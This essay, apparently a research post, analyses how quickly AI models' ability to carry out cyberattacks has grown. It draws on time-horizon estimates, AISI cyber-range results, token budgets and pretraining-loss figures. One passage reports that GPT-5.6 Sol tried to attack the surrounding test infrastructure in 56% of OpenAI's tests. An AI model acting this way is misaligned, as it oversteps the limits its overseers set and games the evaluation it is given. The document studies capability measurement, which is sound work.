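In a long network attack, an agent may read and write tens of millions of tokens before it reaches its goal, so a tester who stops it early will record a failure. Even with a fixed token budget, the length of cyber task that models can complete has doubled every few months since late 2024, and larger budgets make this progress look even faster. Models' general ability also began to improve faster around when reasoning models arrived. But developers were also expanding agent training and spending more on inference at the time, so we can't tell from the timing alone how much reasoning training contributed.

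### How to estimate a time horizon

A time horizon converts results on many tasks into a single length of time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time t that a human expert needs, which can be written as

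P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, because the formula gives 50% when t equals h. The parameter k determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The formula gives 80% when t is h / 4^(1/k), so if k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. It also doesn't show how much success rates vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

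To measure the pace of progress, testers fit an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models at each date. With a doubling time of d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. That factor is about 2.8 for a doubling time of 8 months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months.

### AISI's estimate for cyber tasks

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from late 2024 and allowing 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and in May 2026 AISI could not yet tell whether they belonged to a new, faster trend. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as web exploitation, so they test only parts of an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16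 minutes.

AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by almost half in three months, more than a year after o1-preview came out. The arrival of reasoning models can't explain a revision that late. Either newer models had exceeded the earlier trend, or the first estimate was unreliable.

The second estimate is uncertain too. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those. Within the token limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 solved five. Because Mythos Preview never failed the longest tasks, the data can't show at what length it would start to fail.

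AISI also had few models to work with, but the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. This check can't detect errors in the task times, though, because they affect all the models. At AISI's pace, the horizon doubles about 3.2 times in 15 months. If AISI's estimates of how long people need were right for the short tasks but double the true times for the tasks that determine the newest models' horizons, one of those doublings would disappear and the doubling time would be almost 7 months.

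The choice of software tasks can greatly change METR's estimates. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although METR also included fewer models in the new estimate. METR had human timings for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it now treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

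AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results since o1-preview, close to its own figure of 4.7 months. The agreement gives some support to both figures, but they are not fully independent, because METR's tasks include cybersecurity and both organisations rely on guesses for many of the longest tasks.

### What a fixed budget controls

AISI gives every model the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the trend can't be the result of newer models being allowed more tokens. But models differ in how much of the budget they use well. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, many earlier models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly made their attempts more expensive. A model that keeps making progress up to the limit therefore benefits more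 from the same budget than one that stalls early.

The token limit doesn't control for model size, and larger models usually need more computing power per token. It also doesn't control for pretraining, agent training or specialist data. Because the budget is fixed, larger token allowances can't explain the trend, but any change in the models themselves could.

A low token limit can also hide some progress. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and often only newer models could complete those. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months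 to about 2.9 months.

At the frontier, the larger budget alone raised the estimated 80% horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. Both horizon estimates are rough. The longest task in AISI's suite takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation. The 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect results on the six longest tasks under the same token limit, and may describe the fitted trend rather than the best model.

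These larger budgets are affordable for many attackers. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt and always less than $60. The success rate rises by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubles. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Each doubling would then add about 5.4 points, but the first would take 2 million extra tokens and the last would take 25 million.

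### Why newer models gain more

AISI and Irregular found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow. Both organisations used scaffolds that let agents condense earlier work to fit in the context window. Older models gained less from the larger budgets with the same kind of scaffold, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain the difference.

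The date fits poorly with a simple version of the common-cause claim. If learning to reason at length were enough to let a model use tens of millions of tokens productively, this ability should have appeared soon after o1-preview, not 14 months later. Either a large increase in reinforcement learning or training on long agent tasks would fit the date better.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) examines what improved across ten models, using AISI's results on 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Newer models solved more tasks, with larger gains on hard ones. On the tasks they could solve, newer models also succeeded more consistently and used fewer tokens. All ten models, from o3 to Mythos Preview, have had reasoning training, so the results can't show what that training added.

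Larger token budgets help more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million also added only 0.3 points. METR (2026) considers a single raw score sufficient when a larger budget hardly changes it, which is true of HealthBench. But on the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

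McFadyen and colleagues also tested whether to spend a fixed token budget on one long attempt or ten shorter ones. On five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and a few did worse with it split. In software engineering and advanced mathematics, ten attempts beat one only when the total budget was in the millions. Repeated attempts can make up for low reliability only if each attempt is long enough to finish the task.

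### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's two cyber ranges test whether an agent can link the separate steps of an attack. The Last Ones is the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Cooling Tower also includes operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In both, the agent starts with access to a small network that has no active defenders, and it isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Success on these ranges is therefore weak evidence of an agent's ability to attack well-defended networks.

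The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts but couldn't finish Cooling Tower, where it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, not the industrial ones. A newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

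With only ten attempts, chance could easily explain the rise from three successes to six. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the newer version had improved. Both versions probably came from the same pretraining, though AISI does not confirm this. If they did, later training alone produced the improvement.

The average number of completed steps can be misleading. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten attempts, but it completed all 32 steps in three of them and averaged about 18 in the other seven. That is only slightly above the average of 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished. A few difficult steps may decide most attempts. If so, a small improvement on those steps could greatly increase the number of completed attacks, because the chances of passing each step multiply.

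AISI found that no model could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who allowed only 10 million tokens, or who divided 100 million among ten separate attempts, would therefore have recorded no completed attacks.

McFadyen and colleagues compared five models on this range with up to 100 million tokens each. GPT-5.1 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were still making progress at the limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, apparently because it lacked the ability to get further. The newer version of Mythos Preview had also levelled off, but after completing most of the range. A larger budget thus helps most when a model can continue and still has many steps left.

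McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as "still making progress" if, at the token limit, it was rising by at least 1 percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. With 32 steps, that is a gain of only about a tenth of a step between 50 million and 100 million tokens, so some of the three rising curves could be close to flat.

### Progress before and after September 2024

Epoch AI's index of general ability covers enough models to compare progress before and after the first reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 6 for the best models without reasoning training.

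When o1-preview came out, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models. Extending the non-reasoning line to June 2026 gives a gap of about 18 points. About a quarter of that gap existed at the start, and the rest comes from reasoning models' faster progress.

Introducing a new training method once should raise the line, not make it steeper for almost two years. A steeper line requires something that keeps growing or improving, such as the amount of reinforcement learning, the quality of the training tasks or the number of tokens that models write. Reasoning training could still be the main cause if developers kept doing more of it, but the index doesn't measure how much they did.

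The 18-point gap also depends on extending the old trend past GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model. Two later models without extended reasoning offer a rough check. The Instruct version of Qwen3-235B, from July 2025, scored 139.0, about a point above the extended line. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released the same month, scored 140.6, almost three points above it. Models without extended reasoning evidently kept improving at least as fast as before, although some of them may have learned from reasoning models' outputs.

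Progress may also have sped up gradually, with no sudden break at a particular date. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that several smoothly accelerating curves also fitted each of the three faster measures well.

METR's time horizons have also grown faster recently. METR estimates that they have doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These periods overlap, and the last one begins more than eight months before o1-preview was released, so the effect of the first reasoning models can't be isolated from these figures.

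Individual models are more useful for that purpose. The table gives their 50% horizons on METR's original task set. The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from a short test by METR that OpenAI included in the model's system card.

| Model | Released | Reasoning training | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 5 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | 56 minutes |
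| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | About 30 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 138 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | 289 minutes |

GPT-4.5 had no reasoning training, but its time horizon was more than three times as long as GPT-4o's. That is 1.7 doublings in nine and a half months, or one every 5.6 months, which is faster than METR's long-run pace of one about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, was 2.6 doublings ahead of GPT-4o, so GPT-4.5's gain was about two thirds as large in doublings.

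Scaling up pretraining seems to have helped much more on METR's broader mix of software tasks than on professional exploitation tasks, where GPT-4.5 achieved almost none of the gain from GPT-4o to deep research. But the two-thirds figure is rough. METR's confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from 4 to 18 minutes, and METR had only a week to test an early version of GPT-4.5. It also used a scaffold optimised for o1, and one designed for GPT-4.5 might have raised the model's score.

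METR placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, and found that it had a shorter horizon than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another model without extended reasoning. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4.5 scores higher than that version of Claude, at 137.6 to 134.3, though the margins of error overlap. A model can apparently be stronger in general and still do worse on long agent tasks.

### Why the date can't identify the cause

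The change of pace reflects the combined effect of everything that grew after late 2024. Suppose time horizons doubled twice a year before then and three times a year afterwards. Reasoning training might have produced all of the extra doubling, or only a third of it, with agent training and larger token budgets producing the rest. Both explanations predict the same curve, so adding more leading models to the trend would improve the estimate of the pace without identifying the cause.

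Separating the causes requires cases in which one changes without the others. The cyber horizon grew quickly even though AISI kept its token limit fixed, so rapid progress did not require larger budgets. GPT-4.5 provides a similar test for pretraining, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is close to one for agent training. Spending on reinforcement learning is harder to isolate because developers rarely publish how much they spend on it or how they divide it between reasoning problems and agent tasks.

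Similar comparisons don't yet exist for complete attacks. In AISI's April 2026 comparison on The Last Ones, GPT-4o is the only model without reasoning training. AISI gave it at most 10 million tokens, and no model has finished the range with fewer than 30 million. Testing GPT-4.5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the range with 100 million tokens would show whether a strong model without reasoning training can make use of that many.

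## Later jumps between models that all reason

Large jumps in performance on hazardous tasks have continued even after every leading model had reasoning training. In late 2026, two of OpenAI's reasoning models broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI reasoning model never did. Figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 suggest that better pretraining contributed little to OpenAI's jumps of 2024 and 2025 but could have contributed a lot to those of 2026.

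### What a shared feature can explain

A feature that two models share can't explain the difference between them unless one has more of it. This problem already applied to the increase in exploitation scores from o1 to deep research.

A feature that two models share can also amplify the effect of a difference between them. Suppose a weak base model scores 5% without reasoning training and 15% with it, while a strong base model scores 10% without it and 50% with it. The better base adds 35 points with reasoning training but only 5 without it. A large jump between two reasoning models therefore shows that introducing reasoning training once was not enough to produce today's scores, but reasoning training may still have been necessary for the jump.

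Reasoning models also differ widely at any one time. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes an index of simulated network attacks on which Claude Mythos scored 80, GPT-5.6 Sol 46 and Claude Opus 4.8 36. Anthropic made both Mythos and Opus 4.8. Booz Allen, the consultancy behind the index, upset its own ranking by pairing the low-scoring Claude Sonnet 5 with a cheap extra program, so some of the spread may depend on the scaffold.

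### The Zero Energy network

The clearest recent jump appears in AISI's December 2026 report on Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates a company network. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not plant a route for the models to find. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps.

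| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, but chance can't explain the contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol.

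AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions make the result weaker evidence about attacks on real companies.

The models differ much less on tests of shorter tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores were 100% and 94% on simulated network attacks, and 52% and 51% on avoiding detection.

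Such differences can become large over a long attack because the chances of passing each step multiply. A model with 85% reliability per step has about a 4% chance of finishing 20 steps, compared with 82% for a model with 99% reliability. This is only an illustration, since Irregular's challenges are not single steps of Zero Energy. It is consistent with Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which found that the older model solved all 22 of the medium and hard individual challenges at least once but had clear limitations in orchestration and against well-protected targets.

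Greater reliability may not be the whole explanation. AISI saw the Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments, and build or repair their own tools, behavior it had not seen before in its ranges. However, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

### OpenAI's account of the Astra models

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". That sentence includes two of the competing explanations for the jumps but doesn't indicate how much each contributed.

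OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, and used far fewer tokens. OpenAI worried that models had already seen the material in an existing exploitation test, so it built another from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. GPT-6 Astra was well ahead on that test too, so memorised answers probably don't explain its lead.

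Using fewer tokens could itself have helped GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy. Artificial Analysis' independent *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that it used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks. If AISI gave both models the same token budget, GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to do only about a third as much work before running out.

Alignment training might also raise some scores. OpenAI gave the models very hard exploitation tasks along with opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. A model that attacks the infrastructure instead of doing its task loses points on any test that counts only legitimate solutions.

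More reinforcement learning may have contributed to the later improvement from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had held back some of its larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra while it tightened security, and it restarted the largest on August 28. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If that model came from the restarted run, additional reinforcement learning could explain why its median time on Zero Energy was almost two thirds shorter than GPT-6 Astra's.

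General ability does not explain the Zero Energy result very well. According to gentic.news's summary of AISI's earlier findings, AISI sees cyber skills emerging from general improvements in AI. Yet GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66, so 61 was not the index's maximum. On the coding agent index, GPT-6 Astra gained only 2 points. Either a small general improvement had a very large effect on a long attack, or OpenAI improved something that these indexes hardly measure, such as security knowledge or persistence over many hours.

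### Pretraining loss as a check on the base model

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess whether OpenAI's reasoning models had better base models than their predecessors. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, let them check by publishing the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5.

Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, one takes the probability that the model gave to the correct token, then the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these values:

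loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p_i)

A loss of 0.904 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40% (e^−0.904 = 0.405). A lower loss is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards.

That essay also includes Anthropic's losses. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, presents these losses alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

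| Model | Reasoning training | Pretraining loss | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | No | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | No | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, so o1's 15.5-point lead almost certainly comes from what OpenAI did after pretraining. The Claude figures support Epoch AI's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor share a base model, although equal losses don't prove it.

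The o3 figures matter more for exploitation, because deep research runs on an early version of o3. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and its score was 10 points higher, and neither model had reasoning training. At that rate, which is only a rough guide, the 0.002 reduction in loss from o1 to o3 would account for about 0.7 of the 6.5 points that o3 gained. A generally stronger base model is therefore a poor explanation for the rise from o1 to deep research, but more reinforcement learning and better agent training remain plausible.

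Specialist data also remains a possible explanation. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so a base model could have learned much more about security or laboratory work without noticeably changing this figure. OpenAI also acknowledges that it used only a small amount of text, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026). Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

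thezvi reads the curve as showing little improvement in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. He also notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. GPT-4.5 solved 2% of OpenAI's professional exploitation tasks, while GPT-5.5 could finish The Last Ones. The two models did not take the same test, but the contrast suggests that training after pretraining can make an enormous difference to a model's ability to attack networks.

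### The return of pretraining in 2026

The same evidence makes pretraining a much stronger rival explanation for the newest jumps. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is 0.761, so it typically gives the correct token a probability of 47%.

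One explanation for this sudden change is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from all the delayed research at once. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) considers this the leading hypothesis. If it is right, the jumps of 2024 and 2025 happened during an unusual stall in OpenAI's pretraining and may be a poor guide to the causes of later jumps.

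Ability does not rise at a steady rate as loss falls. At the rate taken from GPT-4.5, the drop in loss from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 would have produced a gain of about 50 points on Anthropic's index, but the actual gain was 27. The estimate for o3 is therefore rough, though at a lower rate pretraining would account for even less of o3's gain. The calculation can't show how much of the Astra models' gain came from pretraining, because pretraining and reinforcement learning both changed and may have amplified each other, as in the example of the weak and strong bases.

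Anthropic's pretraining improved as well. Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well on AISI's earlier ranges, had a loss of 0.250, compared with 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its cyber skill therefore coincided with a markedly better base model. The loss doesn't indicate the model's size, because a developer can lower it with a larger model, more data or a more efficient method.

Training after pretraining still mattered at Anthropic in 2026. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8 for general ability. Claude Fable 5.2 had nearly the same loss, 0.237, but scored 179.4. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the score rose by 4.7 points. These gains are smaller than the one from GPT-4o to o1, but they occurred between models that could all reason.

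### What filtering the training data could show

The effect of specialist data is hard to measure because developers rarely train the same model with and without it. A developer could do this by removing cyberattack material from the training of one of two otherwise identical models. If the model trained with that material scored 90% on a hacking test, the filtered one scored 80%, and their predecessor had scored 30%, the material would account for 10 points of the 60-point gain.

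The filter would then have removed 10 of the 60 points gained over the predecessor, or a sixth. The share is about 27% in log-odds, which give more weight to points near the top of a test because they are harder to gain than points in the middle.

Neither figure would exactly measure the share of the jump that specialist data caused. If the predecessor had also trained on cyberattack material, specialist data could explain the newer model's higher score only if the newer model had more or better material. The case for specialist data would then be even weaker, because the filtered model would have gained 50 points over its predecessor despite training on less of it.

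A filter may also miss a lot, because ordinary code, bug reports and advice for defenders all contain information about how software fails. Removing all of it would make the model much worse at programming. Text written by other AI models could restore some of the removed knowledge, and if the developer filtered only the pretraining data, later practice on programming tasks could rebuild some of the skill. Each of these problems would make specialist knowledge look less important than it is. A filter that removed useful programming material would make it look more important than it is, because the hacking score would fall for reasons unrelated to attacks.

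Such an experiment would therefore give only a rough estimate of what specialist data contributes. It also wouldn't identify the cause of the remaining 50 points, which could come from reasoning training, agent training or a better base model.

### How much of "algorithmic progress" is reasoning training

Kaplan's essay makes the broader claim that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, less than outsiders had typically assumed. If Kaplan is right, using more compute in each training run is a weak explanation for Anthropic's recent jumps.

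But "algorithmic" covers any change that gets more ability from the same compute. Reasoning training qualifies, since Epoch AI estimated that it improved o1's performance on science questions as much as using about nine times the pretraining compute would have. So do better selection of pretraining data and more efficient model designs. Anthropic's figures contain examples of both kinds of change. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, ability rose while the pretraining loss stayed the same. By 2026 the loss was falling quickly, which reasoning training can't explain because it happens after pretraining. Kaplan's statement is therefore evidence against larger training runs as the main cause, but it doesn't favour reasoning training over better pretraining.

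OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, puts more weight on pretraining and describes other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict data. But although GPT-4.5 had the better base by OpenAI's own measure, o3 scored 12 points higher for general ability and solved far more exploitation tasks. The risk of attacks can therefore depend more on how well a developer harnesses a base model than on how well the base predicts text.

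Developers can also replace some pretraining with reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining loss alone would push companies to train smaller base models and use much more reinforcement learning. Companies would have little reason to do this if reinforcement learning only refined what a model had already learned.

Knowing how much reinforcement learning each model received would help to settle whether it caused the later jumps. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, but attributing a jump would require figures for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training added less than 20% to the training compute of early reasoning models, so developers could have expanded it quickly at first. Starting from 20%, a tenfold increase in reinforcement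 learning raises total training compute from 1.2 to 3 times the compute used for pretraining, a factor of 2.5. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 21 times, a factor of 7. Developers could therefore make one very large increase soon after o1, but each later one would require far more compute unless they also made reinforcement learning more efficient.
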